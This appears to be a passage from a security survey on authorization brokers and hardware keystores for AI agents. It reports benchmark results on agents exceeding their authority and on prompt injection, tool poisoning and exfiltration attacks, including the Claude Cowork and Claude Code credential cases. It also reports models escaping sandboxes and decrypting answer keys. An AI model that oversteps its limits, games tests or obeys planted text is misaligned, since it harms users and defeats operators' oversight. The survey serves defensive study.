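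Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic tasks with this structure. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion required two tool results to 93.4% when it required five. Instructions to disclose only what was necessary helped little. In the best case, with the models' reasoning switched on, the average disclosure rate was still 69.8%. The researchers designed every task to make the leak possible, so these figures do not estimate how often such leaks happen in ordinary use.

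Operators of statistical databases have long faced a similar problem, and they check combinations of queries or add random noise to the answers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that these remedies do not transfer directly to agents, which combine many kinds of data by reasoning in ordinary language. A running total is therefore better for tracking payments and numbered records than for tracking what a reader could infer from several documents.

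### Agents that overstep without an attacker

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. Each of the 648 tasks in their Authorization Drift Benchmark has an acceptable way to finish and a tempting shortcut that uses data or tools the task does not justify, goes beyond the request, or continues after the work is done. They evaluated 25,207 runs from 13 models and counted a run as drift if it included any call on a prepared list of unauthorized calls.

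The models that completed the most tasks also drifted the most, when they called tools directly:

| Models | Tasks completed | Runs with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Three Llama models | 27–63% | 3–17% |
| Three Mistral models and MiniMax-M2.7 | 71–83% | 24–39% |
| Five Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90–93% | 43–61% |

Most of the tasks did not force the agents to overstep. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run finished the job without drift. The most common fault was collecting too much data, usually early or midway through a run.

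Changing the software around the model did not solve the problem. When one of the Qwen models had to write a plan before carrying it out, its drift rate fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

One task shows why the boundary can be disputed. A user wants a poll to choose a meeting time, the link to share with the team, and the result once four people have voted. This requires only three calls. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sent calendar invitations and saved a summary, then reported both as completed work and offered to post the result on Slack. One of the tools had returned a field containing a recommendation to send an invitation. Many users would be pleased, but others would want to review the invitations before they went out in their name.

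The benchmark is a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents drift in ordinary use. A task passed the automatic quality check only if agents drifted in at least two of eight trial runs, although people reviewed the tasks that failed. In an audit of 20 tasks, only 12 met all five of Cao and colleagues' own standards. Results also depend heavily on the choice of task. Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57% of runs on this benchmark but leaked nothing in Pandey and colleagues' 80 scheduling runs.

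A benchmark based on real incidents produced a lower rate. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks and ran four recent models on them 6,864 times in total. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% under malicious instructions. Defences against prompt injection therefore address only part of the problem. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Asking may not have caused this difference, since agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to recognize.

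Both benchmarks count overstepping but not refusals of authorized actions, so an agent that refused everything would have a perfect record on drift. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes other tests in which models often refused actions that were authorized but looked risky.

Many of the oversteps in these tests were single calls that a per-call check could have refused if someone had written down the boundary. The testers deliberately left those calls available. An agent cannot send invitations through a broker that offers no call for sending them. Preventing oversteps is harder when the agent needs the call for its own work.

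### Permission and assignment

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) studied agents that share equipment. In one simulation, two agents are each responsible for preparing their own software release, but both use accounts that can cancel the other's jobs. Companies often arrange permissions this way because assignments change much faster than account settings. A violation is any action that changes something and that the system permits but the agent was not assigned.

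Kanchi varied three conditions and ran each combination 52 times for each of three models. The agent's reward depended either on its own result or on how far it beat the other agent. A list of possible actions either included the action against the other agent or left it out. The prompt either stated what that action would achieve or did not. The table gives the number of runs with a violation:

| Reward | Action listed | Effect stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
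|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same tools and permissions whether or not the list included the action, so the way an operator presents the available calls can itself affect behaviour. But leaving an action off the list is not a reliable safeguard. In an early version of a second simulation, in which agents handled security incidents, GLM-5 committed a violation in one of ten runs where the action was unlisted.

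Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, committed no violations in 100 runs between them. The most direct comparison is one condition with only ten runs, in which neither newer model committed a violation, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each did so in nine. When the newer models explained their refusals, they mostly cited harm and fairness and seldom mentioned that the work belonged to someone else, so they might still overstep when doing so looks harmless to them.

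Kanchi then tested two guards that enforced the assignments in the incident simulation. One was a fixed rule that refused any action on another agent's incident, and the other was a language model that judged each call before the agent could make it. Without a guard, Sonnet 4.5 committed violations in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek in 24 of 40. The other agent missed an avoidable deadline in 15 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 with DeepSeek. Both guards stopped every violation, and missed deadlines fell to at most one in 40 runs.

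That last missed deadline happened even though neither agent violated the assignments. The agents shared a limited resource that went to the most severe incident first, and each could set the severity of its own incident. One agent overstated the severity of its incident and displaced the other. Both guards allowed calls that set severity because each agent was acting on its own incident.

This resembles the flaws in the bank modules, where a command accepted a value of the right type without checking that it was correct. A guard can't detect the wrong value without access to the true severity. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a broader group of cases in which an action looks correct and has the user's approval, but breaks a company's rules because of facts the agent does not have.

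Their proposed guard, Sentinel, keeps a map of the organization's people, data and other facts. Before allowing an action, it simulates the action on the map and checks the result against the rules. This can work only if the map contains the relevant facts. In Kanchi's simulation, for example, the severity would have to come from someone other than the agent that benefits from overstating it.

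## A hardware keystore that an agent may call

If an operator approves the exact content of an action before the agent starts work, a guard has something reliable to check the action against. Sambrook and Sovio built a system on this principle in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), in which an agent requests digital signatures from a key inside a hardware device. They found no earlier evaluated system of this kind.

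A digital signature is a value computed from a document with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that document. Agents increasingly need to sign code changes, documents and software releases, but the private key often sits in a file or in memory that the agent's own tools can read. In early 2026, an instruction planted in an email was enough to extract private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes. Sambrook and Sovio moved the key into a device that accepts PKCS#11 commands and let the agent use the device through the Model Context Protocol.

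### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format for connecting language models to tools. The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI services.

An MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its arguments. The agent's software requests the list and passes it to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the software sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. A keystore tool takes the name of a file and returns a signature, so the server that offers it is a broker for the signing key.

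The protocol carries the request but does not determine whether the server should grant it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these calls, requires servers to check inputs and control access, but leaves the method to them. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call. The NSA found that many implementations omit authentication.

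The current version of the protocol, announced in July, removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that must remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can now give the model a handle to pass back. The specification's guidance calls this handle "a name, not a capability", meaning the server should check the caller's authority every time. Sambrook and Sovio's system has its own sessions on top of the protocol.

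### The confused deputy

The device generates the key internally and returns only signatures, so there is no key file that an injected instruction could make the agent print. But it signs any request that arrives in a valid session, whether the request originated with the operator or with a sentence in a stranger's email. Sambrook and Sovio describe this as a confused deputy problem.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story behind the term. About eleven years earlier, Tymshare rented out time on its computers. Its compiler would write debugging output to any file the user named. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

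The user presumably could not have written to that file directly, but the compiler could. Hardy concluded that the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own directory, and no way to specify which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare added the permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because users sometimes had good reasons to send output to other directories, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one.

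Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct output there.

With an agent, the two sources of authority are harder to separate. Hardy's compiler had different code for statistics and for debugging output, while a language model reads the operator's request and the stranger's email together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that the hostile request arrives as text in a document rather than as an explicit call, and that the program deciding what to do with it is probabilistic. A general capability to sign would therefore not help much, because the agent could still use it on the wrong document.

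*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents the distinction between extracting a secret and misusing it, and notes that HSMs confine keys but do not by themselves authorize particular operations. Misuse can do serious damage even when the key stays where it is. The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012) reported that an attack on a server Adobe used to build software had led to malware with a valid Adobe signature. Adobe kept the signing keys in HSMs, and iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware* quoted its confirmation that nobody had extracted the key. Adobe still had to revoke the certificate for all code signed after 10 July 2012, including its own genuine software, and issue updates with a new certificate. The repair in Focardi and Luccio's example was much more selective, because the certification authority revoked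 only the false certificates.

### Two code commits and five layers

Sambrook and Sovio put four layers of checks in front of a fifth layer, the hardware. They explain the layers with two versions of a task in which an agent has to sign a commit, which is a change to a program's code recorded in the version-control system Git.

In Variant A, the operator asks the agent to find a bug, fix it and commit the result. Nobody can approve the content of the fix in advance because the agent hasn't written it yet. In Variant B, the operator has already reviewed an exact patch and asks the agent only to apply and commit it.

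**Layer 1** is registration. The operator registers the agent's public key and the tools it may call, and an unregistered program cannot open a session.

**Layer 2** is the session. The agent receives an encrypted token that contains its identity, its permitted tools, a limit on the number of signatures, an expiry time and the exact text of the operator's request. The system records the request before the agent reads anything from outside, so injected text can't change it. In the tests, a session allowed 15 signing calls and lasted 300 seconds.

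**Layer 3** applies fixed rules, without a language model. It checks the tool and the number of signatures, and then compares the content with any advance commitment. For Variant B, a program the operator trusts computes a hash of the approved content before the agent starts. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the content changes. When the agent requests a signature, the server hashes what it is about to sign and refuses if the two hashes differ. The server compares only content, so the check works the same way however an attacker persuaded the agent.

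This comes close to Hardy's remedy, since the hash both identifies the document and permits its signature. The agent has no command for registering or replacing a hash. The server keeps only the latest hash, because if it stored several, the agent could submit one approved document in place of another. However, the hash covers only the document's content, not the key that signs it, and in the tests the operator's requests left the choice of key to the agent.

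Variant A has no hash to compare, but Layer 3 can still block a forbidden tool or a sixteenth signature, and it marks the session as tainted if the agent has fetched a web page. Reading a local file does not taint the session, because the design assumes that the operator controls the directory. That assumption is generous for a code repository, which may contain text from many strangers.

**Layer 4** is a second language model, which compares the operator's request with the tool, key, file name and other details of the call. It can refuse the call. Otherwise, the call goes to a person if there is no registered hash, the session is tainted or the model's verdict is uncertain. If nobody answers in time, the system refuses the call. Variant A therefore always needs a person's approval, while Variant B can go straight to the device if the session is untainted and the model approves.

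**Layer 5** is the device, which signs and returns the signature.

Neither variant of the prototype quite completes the task. It signs the state of the files and the commit message, but not the timestamp or the link to the previous commit, which do not exist beforehand. Leaving them out makes advance approval possible. A signature that Git itself can verify would take further work.

Git can also request signatures from the device directly, through the standard program OpenSSH. That route skips the first four layers, so Sambrook and Sovio insist that the two routes never share a key. Otherwise, an agent that could run ordinary shell commands on the machine might get signatures without going through any of the checks.

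### Attack trials with an approved document

For the main test, Sambrook and Sovio planted instructions in the material the agent read, using a template from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They combined three ordinary signing tasks with four attacker goals and ran each combination four times on three models, for a total of 144 trials. They then repeated the trials with the full system in place and the correct document's hash registered in advance.

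| Attacker's goal | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with the full system | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 | Hash did not match |
| Sign another document before the real task | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 | Hash did not match |
| Read out a private key | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 | No key file existed |
| All | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 | |

The first two rows are the more informative ones because the agent without the checks was already using the PKCS#11 keystore, and attackers still got the wrong document signed in 18 of 108 trials. In the third row, the comparison system had no keystore and left a key file where the agent could read it.

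The zeros follow almost automatically from the design. A different document has a different hash whatever the model does, so the trials mainly confirm that the program makes the comparison correctly. The 18.1% is much less stable. Sambrook and Sovio told the models to follow all instructions without refusing, to test the system and not the models' caution. They left out a fourth model, Minimax-M27, which fell for only one of 48 attempts and would have lowered the rate to 14.1%. One of the three remaining models scored 14.6% in the published run but had scored 21.7% in an earlier run through a different hosting service.

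The system did not block legitimate work. The models completed all 20 of the harmless tasks they attempted, 10 of them with the checks on. Sambrook and Sovio also attacked the sessions directly 80 times, for example by reusing an old one-time key or altering a token, and every attempt failed.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker who controls an MCP server puts instructions in the descriptions of its tools, which the model reads along with those of every other server. Sambrook and Sovio first tested their three models without any defence, using examples from MCPTox, a public collection. In 60 trials each, the models followed the instructions between 36.7% and 48.3% of the time.

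These examples concerned files, email and the web. When rewritten for signing tools, they worked in only one to three of 32 trials per model, and in none when the operator had registered a hash. Sambrook and Sovio then wrote three examples of their own that tried to redirect a signature. Without the checks, these succeeded in nine of nine trials with gpt-oss-120b and eight of nine with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but never with Qwen2.5-72B. They never succeeded with any model when a hash was registered.

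They also tested the case that resembles Variant A, where the operator has approved nothing in advance. Without the checks, the attacks succeeded in 26 of 30 trials with gpt-oss-120b and in all 30 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None succeeded under the rule that sends such requests to a person.

But no person took part. The system refused each request because nobody answered before the time ran out. In the harmless task that needed approval, the test program approved automatically. The result shows that the request reaches a decision point, but not whether a busy operator would decide correctly. The language-model filter was unreliable, so the system's guarantee depends on a prior commitment or a human decision.

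### The delay, and the limits of the evidence

A signature took about 10 milliseconds on a software emulator and about 350 on a real security chip, excluding the agent's thinking time and any wait for a person. The language-model filter added about a second in either case. An operator can leave out the filter, but then a person has to handle some attempts that it would have refused.

The delays grew when many agents signed at once. With 20 agents on the emulator, the average delay was 0.17 seconds without the filter and 24 seconds with it, because a single local model handled the requests one after another. The chip took 31 seconds on average without the filter, and 67 of 100 requests failed, mostly because sessions expired while the agents waited. Sambrook and Sovio intend the system for occasional, valuable signatures, and such delays would rule out many other uses.

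They ran the attack trials only on the emulator, SoftHSMv2, which imitates a PKCS#11 device but has no physical protection. On the chip, an Infineon trusted platform module (TPM) of a kind found in many computers, they ran functional tests and measured delays. They argue that the attack results would be the same on the chip, which is reasonable because the hash check happens before a request reaches the device. The trials covered only three models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. Both researchers list Huawei, a hardware maker, as their affiliation, and they wrote the attacker's goals themselves. Still, they report the filter's failures and the chip's poor performance in detail, and they have released their code and logs.

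They also compare the system with a much simpler one, a hardware key that signs nothing until a person approves. Variant A is hardly better than that, because a person still has to approve every signature. The system's main benefit is in Variant B, where the operator decides once, before the agent has read anything hostile, and nobody is interrupted later.

### Approving one exact action

Other designs try to make the later approval more precise. In Yu and colleagues' protocol, the agent proposes an operation, and the user approves it with a personal device that signs a hash of the whole operation together with a fresh value. A separate custodian then uses the secret to carry it out. The approval covers more than the content of a document, and an attacker can't reuse it for a different operation. Yu and colleagues measured less than a millisecond of added computing per call, not counting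 the user's reading time.

*Agent Authenticator* reduces the number of interruptions. The user first signs a mandate that lists the services and actions the agent may use and when the permission expires. Routine calls need no further approval. For an action that the mandate marks as risky, the user's phone shows a summary of the exact action, and the user's signed approval is valid only for that action. Nobody has built the full design yet.

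Both this design and Sambrook and Sovio's are open to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype sets no limit on how many requests reach the operator, and *Agent Authenticator* leaves the question to future user studies. In Variant A, the person has to judge a code change that the agent has just written, which takes far more attention than confirming a payment to a familiar supplier. (An approval can also go out of date if something changes between the decision and the action.)

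### Whether the agent can reach the dangerous commands

The keystore uses PKCS#11, whose commands for wrapping and decrypting can together reveal a key. The agent has six tools, which list the keys, read a file, fetch a web page, and sign a file, a commit or the body of an email. None of them can wrap, unwrap or derive a key, encrypt or decrypt data, or change a key's attributes. If the server is the agent's only route to the device, the agent cannot start any of the known command sequences that reveal a key.

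That is a stronger argument than the one Sambrook and Sovio make. They treat key confinement as a basic property of PKCS#11 and expect it on any compliant device, but some of the known sequences work on compliant devices. The protection comes from the short list of tools and covers only callers limited to that list. The server can send the device other commands, and so can any other program on the machine that can log in to the device.

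A model checker could test how much damage such a program could do, but Sambrook and Sovio checked their rules by inspecting and testing the code. They don't list the attributes of the keys on the device, which a formal model would need. One of those keys protects the key that encrypts the server's table of handles, and isn't used for signing. They state that an attacker who broke into the table could confuse one key with another but not extract any. On their TPM, the PKCS#11 software offers only public-key pairs, which rules out sequences that need a secret wrapping key, but the emulator doesn't have this restriction.

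The list has to stay short because a useful addition can undo a protection that depended on its absence, as happened with the two commands that IBM added to the CCA in 2005. For example, the taint mark does not follow web content into a saved file. This is harmless for now because the agent cannot write files, but Sambrook and Sovio warn that an operator who adds a tool for writing files will also have to make the mark follow the content.

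The checks also don't cover the combined effect of several signatures. Every attack in the trials aimed at one wrong signature or at the key itself. The quota counts signatures, and the hash confirms that each document is the one the operator approved. If an operator approves a contract to sell a machine to one buyer and later approves a contract to sell the same machine to another, both hashes match and the keystore signs both contracts.

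## What carries over from hardware modules to agent brokers

The double sale is an invented example, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar real case. Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that runs on the user's own computer. It runs code in a sealed-off virtual machine, and a proxy lets that code send data only to approved internet addresses. One of these is Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own key to that API. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy let the files through to the attacker's account because the API's address was approved.

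Claude had permission to read a user's files and to contact the API, but doing both gave the files to a stranger. The attacker supplied a credential rather than stealing one, much as a dishonest programmer could supply the Visa module with a key of all zeros.

One such case does not show that the history of HSMs is a good guide to brokers. The argument that it is has five premises:

1. Large command sets tend to contain composite violations.
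2. People and programs can find them by searching.
3. Capable AI agents can do that search.
4. Some agents would use what they found.
5. Brokers resemble HSMs in the respects that matter.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Caller | Number of calls | Do calls change the state? | Policy | Feedback to a searcher | How the flaw came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa module | Bank programmer | About 60 | Little, since the host stores the working keys | Exact: no employee learns a customer's PIN | Encrypted values, yes-or-no PIN checks | Inspection, and a program that linked key types |
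| Prism module | Anyone with access to it | About 25 as standard | Yes, each share changes the master key | Exact: nobody learns the keys | Check digits after every share | Researchers' analysis, then a test on a device |
| IBM 4758 with the CCA | Bank insider with some permissions | About 150 | Little, except while officers enter key shares | Exact: no one person extracts a key | Encrypted keys and test values to search offline | Researchers' analysis, then a working attack |
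| PKCS#11 | Any program that has logged in | Varies by device | Yes, attributes go on and off | Exact: a sensitive key never leaves unencrypted | Results and error codes | Analysis by hand, then model checkers |
| Smart contracts | Anyone | Varies, and other contracts add more | Yes, balances and prices | Often unwritten | Profit or loss on a private copy | Real thefts, later AI agents |
| Scheduling assistant | AI agent | 3 | Not needed for the leak | Depends on purpose | None from a single run | A solver that compared two runs |
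| Signing keystore | AI agent | 6 | Yes, the quota and the taint mark | Exact if the operator registers a hash | A signature or a refusal | Analysis of the design, then attack trials |
| Claude Cowork | AI agent following planted text | Every function at the approved addresses | Yes, files and accounts | A list of addresses, with no rule about whose account | Replies from the service | A report from outside the company |

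The keystore's known weakness is a single misdirected signature, so it is not a composite violation like the others.

### Large command sets tend to contain composite violations

The Visa module, the CCA and PKCS#11 came from different organizations, but all three had sequences of permitted calls that produced forbidden results. Bond and Anderson blamed the way interfaces grow, calling "the natural accretion of functionality" one of the great enemies of security. They also doubted that a general-purpose API would work.

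These cases may be unrepresentative, because researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works than a failure to find one. Steel and colleagues tested commercial PKCS#11 tokens, which is the closest thing to a sample, and found some flaw in every token that could wrap sensitive keys. But many of those tokens did not comply with the standard, which is not a composite violation, and researchers have since proved some large command sets safe in particular configurations. The record therefore suggests that interfaces that export keys tend to allow composite violations, but it can't be used to estimate how often brokers do.

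The number of commands also matters less than whether an attacker can use one call to exploit the result of another. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary on agent security, describes an agent asked to summarize a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent changes a customer's email address to one the attacker controls, then triggers a password reset. A customer service agent might well need both calls, and every call passes validation, but together they give the attacker the customer's account.

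### Search can find them

A simple program found one of the Visa module's flaws, and a model checker found attacks on PKCS#11 in seconds. Pandey and colleagues built a similar tool for agents. It uses a logic solver and no language model. Given a model of the agent's tools, the policy and a particular guard, it looks for the shortest permitted sequence of calls that breaks the policy and that the guard cannot detect.

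An attacker needs only one violation, and on a model with 11 actions, finding the shortest one took at most about 0.07 seconds, even when the search had to cover 12 steps. Listing all 29,337 violations with seven steps took 118 seconds.

The speed depends on small, handwritten models. A complete model of a broker would have to include the mail server, the customer database and everything else its calls can reach, which is hardly practical. But this is a bigger problem for the designer than for the attacker, who can try sequences of calls on the real system.

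### Capable agents can do the search

The best evidence comes from smart contracts. Recent agents exploited contract flaws that became public after their training, and they did at least as well on multi-step attacks as on single-step ones.

Those agents had help that an agent behind a broker may lack, such as the contract's code and a private copy to practise on. Many of the flaws were ordinary coding bugs. Nobody in those studies tested an agent against an HSM.

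This objection is largely right about discovery. Agents can clearly build a long sequence once they know where the weakness is, but the evidence that they can find an unknown composite violation behind a broker is still indirect. The objection is weaker on access to the code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) studies open-source agents and assumes that an attacker knows their source code, default settings, log locations and tool names, as is standard in operating system security. An attacker who knows that much can set up a private copy and practise on it. Agents' results on smart contracts have also improved so fast that a designer would be unwise to rely on what agents can't yet do.

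### Some agents would use what they find

Anthropic reports that its models have, without being asked, escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognized a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. It expects stronger models to make fewer mistakes but to be better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

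Other models behaved well in tests, as the two newer Claude models did in Kanchi's simulations. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a planted instruction to forward data to an outsider in all ten runs, and it stayed within the user's consent in ten more. With only ten runs per test, though, the true failure rate in either could be as high as 26%.

An attacker can also supply the intention an agent acts on. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

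That prompt spelled out the steps, so the exercise doesn't show that Claude would have devised them. But an attacker could find the steps beforehand, perhaps with a different agent, and the operator's agent would only have to follow instructions. A broker's designer is then like a bank that trusts most of its programmers but still has to plan for a dishonest one.

### What security researchers have said about the comparison

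Sambrook and Sovio make the most direct comparison. They write that companies have long used PKCS#11 devices to confine signing keys, and that "what changes here is the caller", which used to be a person or a fixed service and is now a language model driven by text it does not fully control. Jin and colleagues argue similarly about key vaults and cloud key services, which let an application use a key without exporting it. They argue that these services are designed on the assumption that the application is trustworthy, which does not hold for an agent that reads strangers' text.

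The contrast is less sharp with bank HSMs, whose designers already distrusted the people writing the calling software. In this respect, a 1980s bank is a closer precedent for someone running an agent than a company that trusts its own applications is. Steel's definition of a security API also fits, because it requires the policy to hold whether the calling code is malicious or "just faulty". It therefore covers an agent that breaks a policy by mistake as well as one that an attacker controls.

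Bond and Anderson suggested that their work might hold general lessons for programming, beyond cryptography. They described a tamper-resistant device as a very well-built software object that other programs can use only through its official methods. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* takes operating systems as its precedent but reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that an agent's security mechanisms must still work when an attacker has taken over the language model.

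Hartman emphasizes that ordinary services have fixed patterns of calls, while an agent decides which services to call and may need to write to Slack for one task and administer GitHub for the next. Permissions fixed in advance are therefore likely to be too narrow for some tasks or too broad for others. A bank could at least work out which commands each employee needed, because the jobs stayed much the same.

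Sambrook and Sovio take the idea of key confinement from HSMs, but not the lesson of the composite attacks. Three differences between HSMs and brokers determine how much of that lesson carries over.

### Exact policies and policies about purpose

Bond and Anderson could state a central rule of the Visa module in one line: the PIN key must stay secret. A program can test a model of the module against such a rule. Many of the rules an operator wants a broker to enforce are harder to write down.

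*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on each tool call. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, planted instructions succeeded about 45% of the time without the checks. With the checks, none of the attacks the benchmark counted succeeded. However, the checks let through some planted instructions that redirected payments to known payees, which the benchmark did not count.

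In the travel tasks, one of the two models emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy did not forbid. In another case, a planted calendar event got through because a check was weaker than the policy clause it was supposed to enforce. An operator therefore has to write a policy that captures what people want and checks that fully enforce that policy.

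Proofs help only with enforcing the rules a broker already has. *Agenra* (2026) uses a core program with machine-checked proofs to decide whether each call obeys the installed rules, but it can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote.

Rules about purpose are harder still, because they depend on human judgment about each task, as with the scheduling assistant. Letting a second language model decide is risky. When Sambrook and Sovio gave a substitute contract a plausible file name ending in "final_approved", their filter approved the signature in all 60 trials.

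HSM policies and broker policies differ in how exact they are, but only by degree. Bank engineers overlooked that an encrypted account number could be a PIN, and Clulow interpreted the promise in PKCS#11 more narrowly than it was worded. Some broker policies, such as a daily limit on payments to one supplier, are as exact as any bank's. The HSM researchers' methods should work well for such rules, but they help much less with a rule that an agent may use private information only for the purpose the user had in mind.

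### Logs, limits and refusals

Someone attacking an HSM could study the manual at leisure and, in several of the published attacks, search for the key on another computer. A broker that handles every call can record, count and refuse calls. This should help most against attacks that need many calls, such as guessing PINs or generating thousands of related keys, and least against a short sequence that works the first time. For example, an attacker can take over an account with two ordinary calls, one to change the email address and one to reset the password, before anyone reads the log.

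The operator also has to build these controls. *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol does not require anyone to log tool calls. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype keeps a log with no protection against tampering, while Jin and colleagues' broker links its records cryptographically so that later changes are detectable. If the broker issues short-lived tokens, as Hartman recommends, it can record that it issued a token but not the calls the agent makes with that token, because those calls do not pass through the broker.

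Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

Refusals can leak information too, as the bank modules' answers to wrong PINs did. If a broker refuses to email a file because it is confidential, the agent learns that the file is confidential and may reveal this in its next message. *Causality Laundering* (2026) treats this as a security problem in its own right. Under its definition, a sensitive action such as sending a message is a violation if a refusal influenced it, unless the policy explicitly allows it.

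A broker therefore has an advantage over hardware security modules, but a smaller one than its position between the agent and the service suggests.

### Calls that reach other services

An analyst can work through the list of commands in an HSM's manual. A broker's own list may be short, but its calls trigger actions in mail systems, file stores and other companies' software. Since the Cowork case, Anthropic has regarded each entry on its list of approved addresses as a grant of every function available at that address, rather than as a filter on destinations. A broker with a single call for sending requests to one address may therefore give an agent dozens of commands that the operator never considered.

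The list can also change without the operator's involvement. According to *ChainWatch*, whoever runs an MCP server can change its tool definitions after the user has approved them, and the user's software has no built-in way to detect this. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) formally requires every call to use the definition the user approved. But a remote tool's behaviour can change even if its definition stays the same. By contrast, when IBM added commands to the CCA, it released a numbered version with documentation that outsiders could analyse.

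Several agents can make the problem worse. If one agent may read customer records and another may send mail, an attacker who controls both can send the records out. Hartman rates such combinations a high-severity threat. In 2001, Bond and Anderson asked the more general question, which they called "an old chestnut", of how to build a secure system from several devices that each enforce a different policy.

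They also described how a new function elsewhere can undo an old protection. A forged payment card does limited damage if cards can only pay merchants online. If the operator later allows transfers between customers' cards, forgery can lead to large-scale fraud, although the card's original functions work as before.

This makes a broker harder to secure than an HSM, so it strengthens the warning from the older cases. It also makes the older methods harder to apply, because they depended on a complete list of commands.

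### Key extraction and policy bypass

The evidence from HSMs is strongest on the extraction of secrets. Researchers obtained PINs, PIN keys and a master key, and ran several of the attacks on real devices. But those attacks used commands that combine keys, encrypt one key under another or reveal information about a secret. Many brokers have no such commands and just add a credential to a request and return the reply. The HSM attacks are direct evidence about brokers that also back up, move or derive keys, but only a loose analogy for simpler ones.

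A simple broker could still leak a credential if a service repeated it in a reply. Jin and colleagues' broker prevents this by removing credentials from replies before the agent receives them. In their tests, prompts designed to expose a web service's key succeeded every time when the agent held the key and never when the broker did. This supports the main reason for using a broker, which is to keep credentials away from the agent.

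The same tests provide almost no evidence about policy bypass. Jin and colleagues also tried to make the agents use credentials on forbidden machines or for forbidden commands. Every attempt failed, even when the agent held the credential itself, so the broker had no misuse to prevent.

Systems other than HSMs provide better evidence about bypass. Claude Cowork uploaded files to the wrong account, the signing keystore signed the wrong documents when its checks were off, and thieves have emptied smart contracts with valid calls. These cases are relevant to a much wider range of brokers, because any broker that can do something useful can do it at the wrong time or for the wrong person.

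Jin and colleagues took this into account when they designed their broker's support for SSH, a standard way to log in to remote machines. The broker logs in itself and runs only commands that fit an approved template on a named machine. They decided against having it use the login key to sign whatever the agent sent, because they judged that misuse of such an interface would be hard to limit. Sambrook and Sovio's keystore, by contrast, has to return signatures because the user wants them, and anyone who receives one can use it wherever the public key is trusted.

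## Designing and checking a broker for agents

The simplest rule for preventing composite violations is to offer few calls and make each one do little. Jin and colleagues follow this rule by running only approved commands. It is harder to control the calls an agent needs for its work.

### Limiting what each call can do

A broker needs to restrict the arguments of each call as well as the list of permitted tools, for example by allowing payments only to suppliers on an approved list. Otherwise, if the broker offers a call for sending money, an attacker can redirect a payment by changing the account number, without using any other tool. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this within-tool hijacking in *ToolFence*. When they removed their guard's checks on arguments but kept its checks on tools, the share of successful attacks in one test rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

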